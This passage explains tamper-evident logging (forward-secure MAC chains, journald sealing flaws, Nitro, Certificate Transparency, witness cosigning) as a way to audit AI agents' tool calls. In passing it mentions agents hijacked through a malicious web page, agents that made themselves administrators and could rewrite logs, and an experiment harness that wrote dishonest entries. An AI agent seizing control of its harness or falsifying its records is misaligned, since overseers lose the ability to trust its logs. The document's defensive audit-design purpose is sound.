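No cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Schneier and Kelsey write that preventing it requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

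The other weakness that Ma and Tsudik identify is *delayed detection*. Suppose the shop's accountant wants to examine the log while it is still on the host. The accountant copies it, checks the hash chain, and sends only the last hash and its code to the shop's server, which can verify the code because it knows A₁. Schneier and Kelsey reason that a correct code on one hash also authenticates every earlier entry. This is true if the host was uncompromised when it computed the code. In the example, however, the last code is z₃, which the intruder could compute over an altered history. The accountant's check would then pass even though the log was false. The server would detect the change only later, when it had the whole log and checked each code, including z₂.

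The keys protect entry 2 only if the reader checks everything. The accountant cannot do that alone, because checking the codes requires the secret keys.

### Logs that anyone can verify

The shop's server could give A₁ to the accountant, who could then check every code but also forge every code. Schemes with shared keys always have this problem. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) gives the example of a listed company's accounts, for which the problem rules out such schemes because present and future shareholders may all want to check the accounts.

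*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) extended the older scheme to digital signatures, which separated verifying a log from writing it. The accountant can check all the signatures at once without asking the shop's server, so detection is no longer delayed. Truncation is still a problem because each signature covers only the entries up to its own position, so a shortened log also ends in a valid signature.

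Ma and Tsudik deal with truncation by keeping a single running code for the whole log. In the version with shared keys, the host updates it at every entry:

μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(Aᵢ, eᵢ))

The host then erases both the previous value μᵢ₋₁ and the individual code, and moves on to the next key. After entry 2 of the example, it holds μ₂ but no earlier value. An intruder who wants the log to end at entry 1 would need μ₁, which the host has erased and the intruder cannot recompute without the erased keys. This version keeps two running codes with separate starting secrets, one for ordinary verifiers and one for the trusted machine. A dishonest verifier can forge the first code but not the second, so it may deceive other verifiers until the trusted machine checks the log.

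A second version uses *forward-secure aggregate signatures*, which combine in the same way. The host generates a key pair at the start, an outside authority certifies the public key, and anyone with a copy of the log can verify it. Ma and Tsudik compare the schemes as follows.

| Scheme | Who can verify | Resists truncation | Resists delayed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Yee | Holders of the starting secret | No | No |
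| Schneier and Kelsey | Holders of the starting secret | No | No |
| Logcrypt | Anyone | No | Yes |
| Running code with shared keys | Holders of a starting secret | Yes | No |
| Aggregate signatures | Anyone | Yes | Yes |

With one signature for the whole log, as in the last row, a verifier can tell that something is wrong but not where. The host could also keep the individual signatures, but anyone could then combine some of them into a valid signature for a shorter log. Ma and Tsudik's scheme needs a further extension to prevent that.

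Signatures are also slow. On a laptop of the time, the fastest of three variants took 5.55 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, and about 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries. The variant that needed the least storage took 30 milliseconds and about 331 seconds for the same tasks. Both are fast enough for a harness that logs a tool call every few seconds, but too slow for an operating system that records thousands of events per second.

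LogFAS, a scheme by Yavuz and colleagues, reduces the verifier's work to a small, fixed number of computationally heavy operations, however long the log is. It also lets the verifier check selected entries without allowing undetected truncation. But a key-generation centre has to prepare all the keys in advance, for a fixed maximum number of entries, and give them to the logging machines. The auditor therefore also has to trust whoever runs the centre.

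### Seals in the Linux journal

Most Linux distributions use systemd, a collection of programs that start and supervise the rest of the system. Its logging service, *journald*, has been able to seal its logs since 2012. Once an administrator sets up the keys, journald seals whatever programs send to it. This doesn't protect an agent's transcript in an ordinary file unless the harness also writes it to the journal. The Ghaf platform uses sealing to protect audit logs against attackers who gain full control of a machine, and its *Forward Secure Sealing* documentation states that any modification to sealed entries is detectable.

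The keys come from a method in Marson and Poettering's *Practical Secure Logging* (2013). In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an auditor who wants to check entry one million must hash the starting secret almost a million times. Marson and Poettering designed a *seekable* sequence, in which the auditor can jump directly to any key while the host can only go forward one step at a time. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

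Repeated squaring is one way to provide such a shortcut. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, p and q. At each step, the host replaces its value x with x² mod N. Going back would mean taking a square root modulo N, which is as hard as factoring N. But someone who knows p and q can take i steps at once by computing x to the power 2ⁱ modulo N, because they can first reduce that huge exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). The auditor keeps p and q, and the host must not have them.

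journald does not seal each entry separately. It divides time into fixed intervals, as Bellare and Yee did, and seals the entries of each interval with that interval's key. With intervals of 15 minutes, a year has 35,040 keys, and an auditor interested in one afternoon in November can go straight to the right ones. Because every key belongs to a particular stretch of real time, the auditor can also verify an excerpt without the rest of the log.

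The disadvantage is that messages are unprotected until they are sealed. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, give an example with messages at 8:01, 8:04, 8:13, 8:16 and 8:32. By 8:35, the host has sealed the first three with the key for 8:00 to 8:15 and the fourth with the key for 8:15 to 8:30, and it has destroyed both keys. The 8:32 message has not yet been sealed. Someone who broke in at 8:35 would find the current key and could alter that message, but the scheme should protect the other four.

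An agent can finish a whole run in the 15 minutes between seals. The five tool calls in the refund case might take less than a minute. If the agent ran at 8:31 and an intruder arrived at 8:35, before the next seal, the whole run would be unprotected even though the journal is sealed regularly. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme would have secured each entry as soon as the next key replaced the old one.

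### Three flaws and a disputed report

In early 2023, Felix Dörre and Astrid Ottenhues of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology examined whether journald's sealing protects logs as its manual describes. The manual said only that sealing "may be used to protect journal files from unnoticed alteration", so they first turned this into a testable definition in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (2023).

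Their definition is a game in which an attacker may send messages to the log and watch it grow. The attacker then breaks in, receives everything on the host, including the current key, and produces a journal. The attacker wins if the verification tool accepts this journal for all intervals before the break-in, but a query for the entries from those intervals gives a different result than it would on the original journal. The definition covers deletion as well as alteration, and it exempts the interval of the break-in, which no such scheme can protect.

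journald failed the test. Dörre and Ottenhues found three flaws, and each broke a different guarantee.

- The most serious affected forward integrity itself. An intruder could replace entries from intervals that journald had already sealed, and the verification tool reported no problem.
- Another affected completeness, since a truncated log could still pass verification.
- The third affected what an auditor sees when searching the journal, for example for the messages of one program. Sealed messages could be missing from some of these views even though they were still in the file.

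All three flaws had been in journald since sealing was introduced in 2012. During those years, an altered log could have passed the official check. The researchers confirmed the most serious flaw on a running copy of journald.

Marson and Poettering's method for generating keys was sound. According to Dörre and Ottenhues, the flaws arose from combining it with a complicated file format, not from simple programming mistakes. The format had to handle indexes, several kinds of timestamp and intervals in which nothing happened, and the proof for the key generator did not cover these features. Dörre and Ottenhues later proved that a corrected version of the scheme satisfies their definition, provided that the key generator and the authentication code are secure.

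The researchers had written to systemd's security contact on 18 January 2023. By their account, they received an acknowledgement on 7 February. They asked again on 17 March and received a reply denying that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. After some further discussion, the developers stopped responding on 20 March. The researchers do not report the developers' reasons.

The lack of a written guarantee may have contributed to the disagreement. According to systemd's *Journal File Format*, the code is correct wherever it differs from the document. This rule is sensible for a programmer who needs to read a journal file, but it gives an auditor no independent standard for judging the code. Dörre and Ottenhues have the better case, at least on the most serious flaw, because forward-secure sealing exists to protect old entries after a break-in, and a version that cannot do this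 has no obvious use.

The developers eventually merged patches for the two more serious flaws into systemd version 255. With these patches, the verification tool checks more strictly that seals match the time of the entries they cover and that no sealed interval is missing. For the third flaw, Dörre and Ottenhues recommend more thorough checks of the indexes, but their patch for it was not among those merged. They also leave open whether verification detects gaps when a log spans several files.

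Public databases still reflect the dispute. OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), an open vulnerability catalogue's entry on the truncation flaw, quotes the denial and was still labelled "disputed" after an update in October 2026. Debian's *CVE-2023-31439*, on the flaw that affected past entries, lists versions 257 and 262 as vulnerable, rates the flaw "unimportant" and notes that systemd's developers dispute it. This listing is hard to reconcile with a fix in version 255. Most likely nobody updated the entry after the merge, since maintainers have little reason to return to a flaw that is disputed and rated "unimportant". Debian's *CVE-2023-31437* lists the third flaw as open in the same distributions, which fits the researchers' account.

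An auditor therefore has to check the software version on both the machine that verifies the journal and the host that wrote it. The patch that Dörre and Ottenhues proposed for the most serious flaw changes only the verification tool, so an auditor with a current tool can also use it on journals from older hosts. Their proposal for truncation also changes what the host writes, so an unaltered journal from an older host may fail the new check because the host logged nothing for a while.

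### Nitro and the cost of sealing every event

Even a very short window before each seal can matter. Many logging systems place an event in a queue and write it to the log a moment later. In 2020 Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues showed that an intruder may be able to gain control of the machine within that moment, before the record of the break-in is protected. Their system, KennyLoggings, therefore computes a code for each event immediately, inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. QuickLog2, from 2022, made this faster by keeping one running code.

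The next obstacle was speed. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) measured how much processor time QuickLog2 added to the programs it was recording, and found increases of between 15.9% and 895.1%. QuickLog2 also lost entries when the machine was busy, which leaves an auditor without those events just as if an intruder had deleted them.

Their system, Nitro, records *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the kernel, for instance to open a file or a network connection. It runs as a set of small programs that the kernel checks before loading, so an administrator does not have to rebuild the kernel. Nitro keeps a secret state S, a key K and a running code T. For each event M it computes

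T′ = T ⊕ G(K, M)

S′ = F(S, 0) and K′ = F(S, 1)

where G produces an authentication code, F produces values that look random to anyone who does not know S, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The new values overwrite the old ones immediately. From time to time Nitro also stores an encrypted copy of T. If the final check fails, the auditor can use these copies to find out how far the log is still intact. Encryption is necessary because an intruder could otherwise take an old value of T and present a shortened log that matched it.

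Most of the gain in speed comes from the engineering around these formulas. Each processor core has its own state, key and running code, so the cores do not have to wait for one another. On the 36-core test machine, the secrets took up about 1.2 kilobytes. Nitro also writes compact entries, which leaves much less text to authenticate. In a simulation of a mail server, entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux audit service.

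Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as the Firefox browser. They ran each test 30 times. The table gives the share of log data lost in the stress tests. The researchers made eAudit-SEC by adding Nitro's method to eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection.

| System | Tamper-evident | Mail server simulation | Compiling the Linux kernel | Worst of seven tests |
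|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.92% | 30.92% | 98.03% |
| eAudit-SEC | Yes | 35.67% | 9.75% | 52.11% |
| eAudit | No | 1.94% | 0.00% | 4.94% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.37% | 0.00% | 2.17% |

The comparison between eAudit-SEC and Nitro is the most informative because both use the same cryptography. eAudit-SEC added it to a logger designed without it, which greatly increased losses, while Nitro was designed around it and lost less than the original unprotected logger. Viet Tung Hoang worked on both QuickLog2 and Nitro, so the researchers who reported QuickLog2's poor figures were not criticizing a stranger's work.

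These results are from the heaviest load, with 16 threads running at once. A host on which dozens of agents compile and test code might come close to that load. The researchers report a similar trend at their other settings but did not measure losses with everyday software. Even Nitro lost about 2% in its worst test, so an auditor could not conclude that an event never happened just because it was missing from the log.

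A variant, Nitro-R, discards repeated events before authenticating them, which reduces the overhead by a further 34% on average. This suits an investigator tracing an attack, but is less useful to an auditor who needs to know how often an agent did something.

A log of system calls also contains different information from a harness's record. In the refund case, Nitro could record that the harness opened a connection to the payment company, but it would not record the manager's approval or that the agent had asked for $450.

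### Compromised hosts and dishonest operators

Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has gained control of the machine, because it will then write whatever the attacker wants. They add that an intruder who leaves the old entries alone and continues the log may give the auditor no sign of when the break-in happened. Entries from before the break-in are safe, but the auditor may not be able to tell which ones those are.

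With agents, the intruder may be the program being logged. If a malicious web page hijacks an agent but the agent still acts only through its harness, the log still works because the harness keeps recording the agent's tool calls. New entries lose this protection if the agent gains control of the harness or the key. On the cluster with the message board, a forward-secure log whose starting secret was kept elsewhere could have shown whether anyone had altered messages from before the agents became administrators. It could not have shown whether later messages were authentic, and the investigators would have needed other evidence to establish when the agents became administrators.

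Logs with forward integrity also depend on the machine writing honest entries in the first place, as Kelsey warned in a July 2006 mailing-list discussion, *Interesting bit of a quote*. The harness in Dai and colleagues' experiment did not write honest entries.

The largest gap in all these schemes is that they offer little protection against a dishonest operator. They protect what the host wrote before it was compromised, but a dishonest support firm has controlled its host from the first entry and can copy each key before the host erases it. If the firm also runs the trusted machine, it doesn't need to copy the keys, because it holds A₁ and can derive all the later ones. It can then write a new history with a refund of $45 and compute a correct code for every entry. A firm that seals its logs with journald and keeps the verification key itself can do the same. Such a log is almost no evidence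 against the firm, though it is still good evidence against an outside intruder.

Public verification does not change this, because a firm that kept its first signing key can sign a second history just as validly. It would help more if the shop held the starting secret and received the log often. The firm could then rewrite only the entries it had not yet sent. Schneier and Kelsey describe the frequency of contact as a "knob" that the designer can turn according to how often they expect a compromise. If the operator might be dishonest throughout, contact has to be as frequent as possible, which means the shop is keeping its own copy of the log.

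Schneier and Kelsey envisaged tamper-resistant hardware and regular inspections, in addition to the cryptography, for machines held by someone only marginally trustworthy. They also proposed that machines record one another's latest hashes in their logs, so that anyone who rewrote one log would contradict the others. This constrains the support firm only if some of the machines belong to someone else, because the firm could rewrite all the logs on its own servers together.

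## Certificate Transparency and its Merkle-tree log

A forward-secure log gives little protection against a firm that has controlled its own machine from the first entry. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, was designed to allow for the possibility that any company keeping one of its logs might cheat from the start.

When a browser opens a secure connection to the shop's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a *certificate authority* vouches that a certain public key belongs to the shop's domain name. Browsers trust many authorities, and in principle any of them can issue a certificate for any name. If an authority makes a mistake or is tricked, a stranger may obtain a valid certificate for the shop's name and pose as the shop. The shop isn't involved, so it has no reason to suspect anything. Ayer (2021),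 in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, writes that such certificates usually went unnoticed before Certificate Transparency. The logs have since led browsers to stop trusting several authorities.

Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper, proposed the design in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Certificate authorities issue certificates and submit them to logs that anyone can read. Anyone can also check that entries have only been added to a log, with none changed or removed. The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a wrong certificate, but they give the party named in it a chance to find out.

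### A tree of eight certificates

The logs use a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes whose single top hash commits to every entry below it. Suppose a log holds eight certificates, e₁ to e₈. The keeper hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. With a to h for the hashes of the eight entries, and ab for the hash that joins a and b, the rules for entries and for pairs are:

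a = SHA-256(0 ‖ e₁)

ab = SHA-256(1 ‖ a ‖ b)

The 0 and the 1 are single bytes in front of the data. They distinguish the two kinds of hash, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

```
                  root
             /            \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
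    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
    |    |  |    |    |    |  |    |
    e₁   e₂ e₃   e₄   e₅   e₆ e₇   e₈
```

If someone changes e₃, then c, cd, abcd and the root all change. The last hash of a hash chain commits to the earlier entries just as strongly, but an auditor needs very little data to check the tree.

Say e₃ is the certificate for the shop's website, and the shop wants to know whether it is in the log. The shop has the certificate and the root. The keeper sends three hashes, d, ab and efgh, and the shop computes

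c = SHA-256(0 ‖ e₃)

cd = SHA-256(1 ‖ c ‖ d)

abcd = SHA-256(1 ‖ ab ‖ cd)

root = SHA-256(1 ‖ abcd ‖ efgh)

If the last value matches the root the shop already had, e₃ is the third entry in the log. The three hashes form an *inclusion proof*, which the shop can check without seeing the other seven certificates. A keeper can't feasibly invent three hashes that lead from some other certificate to the same root, because it would have to find two inputs with the same digest.

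A *consistency proof* shows that a later tree extends an earlier one. Suppose the log held six certificates on Monday and eight on Tuesday, and an auditor kept Monday's root. The left branch of a tree always takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the number of entries, so on Monday it held four certificates and the right branch held two. On Tuesday the keeper sends abcd, ef and gh, and the auditor computes

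Monday's root = SHA-256(1 ‖ abcd ‖ ef)

efgh = SHA-256(1 ‖ ef ‖ gh)

Tuesday's root = SHA-256(1 ‖ abcd ‖ efgh)

If both roots are correct, the first six certificates are unchanged and in the same order, and the keeper has only added to the end. Had the keeper altered e₃ overnight, Tuesday's tree would have a different hash in place of abcd. The old hash would then give the wrong root for Tuesday, and the new one would give the wrong root for Monday. The auditor would also detect truncation, since a tree of five entries can't extend a tree of six. These checks work only if the auditor kept Monday's root, just as the shop in the refund case had to keep its copy of h₅.

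### Twenty hashes for a million entries

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. The number of hashes therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of entries.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof, at most | Size at 32 bytes per hash |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
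| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than that.

A hash chain has no such shortcut, because the auditor has to follow every link between the entry and the latest hash. The tree in Certificate Transparency is nearly the same as one that Crosby and Wallach proposed in 2009 in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. To prove that their log of 80 million events contained one event picked at random, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data, whereas their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes. That is more than the table gives, partly because their proofs also include the path to the newest entry. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if the signatures were computed elsewhere, and it could handle more than 8,000 audits per second. Even on 2009 hardware, this would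 have been enough for the tool calls of a great many agents.

Small proofs also let auditors divide the work. Each organisation that uses a shared log can check its own entries and only occasionally compare its findings with those of the others.

Crosby and Wallach rejected forward integrity as the goal because the log's keeper may be dishonest from the start. They therefore have to assume that at least one honest auditor examines the log, since otherwise nobody would detect tampering. They also require whoever submits an event to pass the keeper's signed answer to auditors immediately. A submitter that later colludes with the keeper then can't help it rewrite the event, because the auditors already have the evidence.

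### Signed tree heads and the promise to include an entry

A root is useful as evidence only if the keeper can't disown it. In Certificate Transparency, the keeper therefore signs each new root together with the number of entries and the time. This *signed tree head* commits the keeper to one history of the log at that size.

Laurie and colleagues wanted authorities to be able to issue certificates without waiting for the next tree head. The authority first submits a *precertificate*, which has the same contents as the planned certificate and a marking that makes browsers reject it. The keeper replies at once with a *signed certificate timestamp*, a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, conventionally 24 hours. The authority usually embeds this timestamp in the finished certificate, and the visitor's browser checks the keeper's signature on it.

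The browser therefore sees a promise of inclusion rather than a proof. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) calls it an *omission attack* when a keeper signs a timestamp but never adds the certificate. Anyone who has the timestamp can ask for an inclusion proof once the period is over, and if the keeper cannot supply one, its own signature is evidence against it. Because the request reveals which website somebody visited, Laurie and colleagues suggest going through a trusted auditor or asking about a batch of certificates at a time.

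### Monitors, and what they cannot see

Certificate Transparency relies on *monitors* to read the logs. A monitor fetches the latest tree head, checks its signature, downloads the new entries and confirms that they produce the root in the tree head. It repeats this for each new tree head. Many monitors also search the entries for particular domain names and alert the owners, sometimes for a fee. A monitor can detect a new certificate for a domain but can't determine whether the owner requested it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* points out that deciding a certificate is false therefore depends on what the owner knows.

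In autumn 2026, attackers took over the registries for internet addresses ending in .gh, .sl and .as, the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and obtained certificates for several of Google's domains and for other organisations' domains. Google writes in *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) that it had no reason to think the certificate authorities had done anything wrong, because the attackers had changed the address records that show who controls a domain. Google blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome, then searched the logs for other victims and blocked the certificates the attackers had obtained for their domains too. The log entries were all accurate, so only someone who knew who really owned the domains could tell that the certificates had gone to the wrong people.

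Monitors can miss a malicious certificate if the log's keeper presents a split view, showing different versions of the log to different parties. *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on private database lookups, gives an example in which a dishonest keeper maintains two copies of its log, only one of which contains a malicious certificate. The keeper shows that copy to browsers, which treat the certificate as open to public scrutiny, and shows the other to monitors, which find nothing to report. All the proofs are valid because each copy is internally consistent.

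As with the support firm's two hash chains, someone from each group has to compare the signed tree heads they received. Two signed tree heads with the same size and different roots are proof of misconduct that the keeper can't deny. If the sizes differ, the auditor can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the keeper won't be able to produce. Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who checks the logs to exchange tree heads, a practice they called gossip, and left the method to a later document. Another remedy is to have independent witnesses cosign each tree head.

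### The bit that ended Yeti 2022

Logs have failed several times, though the documented cases look more like accidents than fraud. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter, the monitor Ayer runs, raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log kept by the certificate authority DigiCert. Cert Spotter had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root, which differed from the root DigiCert had signed for a log of that size.

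Ayer reported the problem to a public mailing list the next morning. Google's own monitoring had also detected it. Later that day Ayer traced it to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. DigiCert reported that the entry had shifted by one bit before the signing. To test this, Ayer computed the correct hash and flipped each of its bits in turn. The hash fitted the tree when the lowest bit of the first byte was flipped. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit.

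DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It would have needed a certificate that hashed to the wrong value, which nobody can feasibly construct. It also couldn't sign a corrected tree head, because it would then have signed two different roots for the same tree size, as a log keeper presenting a split view would. Google announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) that Chrome would retire the log from 21 July, and stressed that it had no evidence of any fault by DigiCert.

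The checks caught one wrong bit among 65 million entries, but they showed only that the entries and the root did not match. The reason came from DigiCert's explanation and Ayer's experiment. A log keeper with something to hide might also have blamed a cosmic ray. Certificate Transparency mostly avoids having to judge intent by retiring the log whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

It can be this strict because no single log is indispensable. Certificates carried timestamps from several logs, and only one of those logs had to be in good standing when the browser checked, so websites kept working. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, none of which affected web users. In 2020 somebody compromised a log's private key, which would have let them forge timestamps for certificates that were never in the log. Browsers retired that log as well, but still counted its timestamps towards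 the minimum number. DigiCert lost another log, Yeti 2025, to unrecoverable errors in July 2025 (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

### How the logs run in 2026

The original design has become expensive. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that also keeps logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt's logs cost almost a million dollars a year in cloud services, and that the database for a single six-month log had reached 7 to 10 terabytes. Monitors that tried to read everything sometimes overloaded these databases. Limiting their requests protected the databases but slowed the monitors, which made the logs less useful for catching false certificates quickly.

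Let's Encrypt therefore announced that it would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026 and write only to a new type of log, which Filippo Valsorda had proposed in 2023. The new logs use the same tree, but the keeper publishes it as fixed files of 256 hashes or certificates each, which are much cheaper to store and serve. The keeper also now waits until a certificate is in the tree before signing its timestamp. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* limits the delay for the new logs to one minute. Google at first required every certificate to have a timestamp from at least one log of the old type. By November 2025, Chrome had approved new logs from three companies, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that rule. It no longer appears in Chrome's policy.

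The practical effect of the change was visible in August 2026, when someone copying certificates from elsewhere sent Valsorda's own log, Tuscolo2026h2, several times its usual traffic. Valsorda (2026) reported the next day, in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, that for half an hour the log rejected most submissions and took up to 80 seconds to handle others. An automatic alarm went off because the log's tree head had fallen behind. Still, every certificate the log accepted was in the tree within 60 seconds. In older designs, a slowdown like this led to signed promises that the keeper then failed to meet.

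Browsers make the system compulsory. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must have different operators. A certificate that doesn't meet these requirements fails to validate in Chrome. Company administrators can make exceptions, and a copy of Chrome that has not received a new list of logs for 70 days stops enforcing the rule, because it might otherwise reject certificates that rely on logs missing from its outdated list.

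Since June 2026 Google has also required certificate authorities to record every precertificate and finished certificate in at least one log. DigiCert told its customers that the requirement would include its test certificates.

Google also checks the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time tests of whether each log is reachable, whether it includes the certificates it should and whether its tree is consistent. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours.

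The next change is a response to quantum computers. Signatures that can withstand them are larger than current ones, and a secure connection with Certificate Transparency involves several. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme in February to address this. The proposed replacement for current certificates, *Merkle Tree Certificates*, combines issuing with logging. Each authority keeps a log of everything it issues, and other parties cosign the log. The certificate itself contains an inclusion proof, so a browser would check that the certificate is in the log instead of relying on a promise to add it. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, Google expects the new certificates to be available very early in 2027. Most other major browsers have announced support.

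### Certificates compared with agents' actions

Laurie and colleagues call their log a general mechanism, though they describe its use only for certificates. The tree can hold any list of entries, including an agent's tool calls. In *Right to History* (February 2026), Zhang observed that nobody had applied such logs to agents' actions, and built one for that purpose. But much of what Certificate Transparency achieves depends on conditions outside the tree, and most of these are harder to meet for agents.

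Each entry in a certificate log is a certificate or precertificate signed by the authority. The log exists to expose what authorities sign, so the entry is itself the evidence. The log's keeper must also store the whole chain of signatures above the certificate, so that an authority cannot escape blame by submitting an incomplete one. An entry in an agent's log only describes something that happened elsewhere, and neither a Merkle tree nor a hash chain can show that the description is true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that they have to trust whoever submits an event to do so correctly, and for an agent the submitter is the harness.

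The certificate logs are nearly complete because Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. An authority could still issue one, but the buyer would find that it doesn't work in Chrome. In the refund case, the payment company could similarly decline any refund request that arrives without a signed timestamp from a log. But it would have to turn away a paying customer, and the rule would achieve little unless other payment companies adopted it too, whereas a few browser makers could impose theirs on the whole web. Some of the agent's actions also never reach an outside party that could refuse them, such as reading an order or running a command on the support firm's own server.

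Publishing certificates does websites little harm, since they already show them to every visitor, so the 2013 design forbids log keepers to impose any conditions on reading the log. But a log of refunds contains customers' names, purchases and complaints, which the shop can't publish. If the keeper published only hashes of the entries, outsiders could still check that no entries had been changed or removed, and the shop, which has its own entries, could check that they were included. Outsiders couldn't notice other problems, though, because they would need the entries themselves. Ayer found the flipped bit by hashing the entries, and Google found the other victims of the October attacks by reading the names on certificates that weren't its own.

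The names also determine who should watch the log. A domain owner only has to look for its own name, and it knows which certificates it ordered. The shop could similarly watch for refunds made on its behalf, but judging them is harder because it deployed the agent to avoid deciding each refund itself. A refund it didn't expect may be correct. The shop can still check each refund against fixed rules, such as the fraud check above $400, as long as the log contains the relevant fields. A customer whose details the agent emailed to the wrong person is worse off, because they have no reason to look in any log.

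Certificate Transparency also leaves time to react. An authority can revoke a false certificate and a browser can block it, as Chrome did in October, so finding out a day late is often good enough. But a refund issued by an agent may be hard to recover, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. A log could help deter or explain such actions, but it couldn't reverse them. Logging each action before it takes place would at least ensure that the entry exists, just as new certificate logs record an entry before signing its timestamp. But the agent would then depend on the log. If the log were overloaded for half an hour, as Tuscolo2026h2 was, the agent would have to stop working or continue without logging. Certificate authorities can switch to another log because browsers accept logs from several log operators.

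The main safeguard against a dishonest log keeper is that there are several keepers, at least two for each certificate. The system also relies on outsiders who collect tree heads from all of them. Let's Encrypt and DigiCert both keep logs and are also certificate authorities, so the logs are not independent of the companies they are supposed to check. A support firm that keeps the only log of its own agent could use the same tree and sign the same kind of tree head, but it would still decide who received the tree heads. Zhang's log, which runs on the user's own computer, has the same weakness. Someone with full control of the machine can stop the logging program and rebuild the whole tree. The program can export its roots, but nothing outside it yet compares them.

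## Independent witnesses that cosign a log

To check the support firm's log, the shop has to keep an old hash or tree head and find out whether other readers received the same one. Outside parties can help with both. Timestamping services have signed evidence that data existed by a certain time since the 1990s. Witnesses are a newer idea, and they also make it harder for a log keeper to show different versions to different readers.

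### Timestamps from a third party

A timestamping authority can date a log without seeing it. The support firm hashes its log and sends the hash. The authority adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. Years later the firm can produce the log and the signed statement, and an auditor can recompute the hash and check the signature. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines the format of the request and the reply.

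The timestamp shows only the latest date the entry could have been written. If a log entry is dated 9 March but its timestamp is from June, the firm may have written it in May.

The auditor also has to trust the authority. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that anyone who steals its secret key can forge pre-dated timestamps for any document. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a defence against a dishonest authority, in which each timestamp depends on a hash of those before it and customers keep their own timestamps. To backdate a timestamp, the authority would have to contradict one that another customer already holds. They also described a version without a central authority, in which the document's hash selects several other users, in effect at random, who must each sign the time, so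 a cheat can't choose friends to sign.

But a timestamp doesn't show that a document is the only version. The support firm could have two logs timestamped on the same evening, one recording a refund of $450 and the other a refund of $45, and both timestamps would be genuine. To prevent this, somebody has to remember which log they saw and refuse to sign a conflicting one.

### How a witness checks a log

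Syta and colleagues proposed *witness cosigning* for any organisation whose signed statements many people rely on, including log keepers. The organisation publishes a list of independent witnesses and collects their signatures on each statement before releasing it. Readers reject statements with too few signatures. Someone who has stolen the organisation's key therefore can't secretly deceive a single victim unless they also control enough witnesses. Otherwise, they would have to show the false statement to an honest witness.

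The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies how witnesses cosign Merkle-tree logs. A witness has to store only the last tree head it cosigned for each log. Suppose the support firm records its refunds in such a log, which had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday.

1. The firm signs Tuesday's tree head and sends it to the witness, along with the old size, six, and a consistency proof from six entries to eight.
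2. The witness checks the firm's signature and confirms that six was the size of the last head it cosigned. If it wasn't, the witness refuses and replies with the size it has on record.
3. The witness checks the consistency proof. If the size hasn't changed, it checks that the root hasn't either.
4. The witness saves the new head, and only then signs it with the current time and returns the signature.
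5. The firm attaches the cosignatures to the head. A reader counts the valid ones and, if there are enough, uses the head to check inclusion proofs.

The reader can check the cosignatures offline with the witnesses' public keys. If a consistency proof fails, the witness may keep the request, because the firm's signature on it could be evidence of misconduct. The first time a witness cosigns a log, it has no earlier head to compare with the new one, so that cosignature can't show that entries had only been added up to then.

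The witness receives sizes, hashes and signatures, but no entries, so cosigning the refund log wouldn't reveal customers' names.

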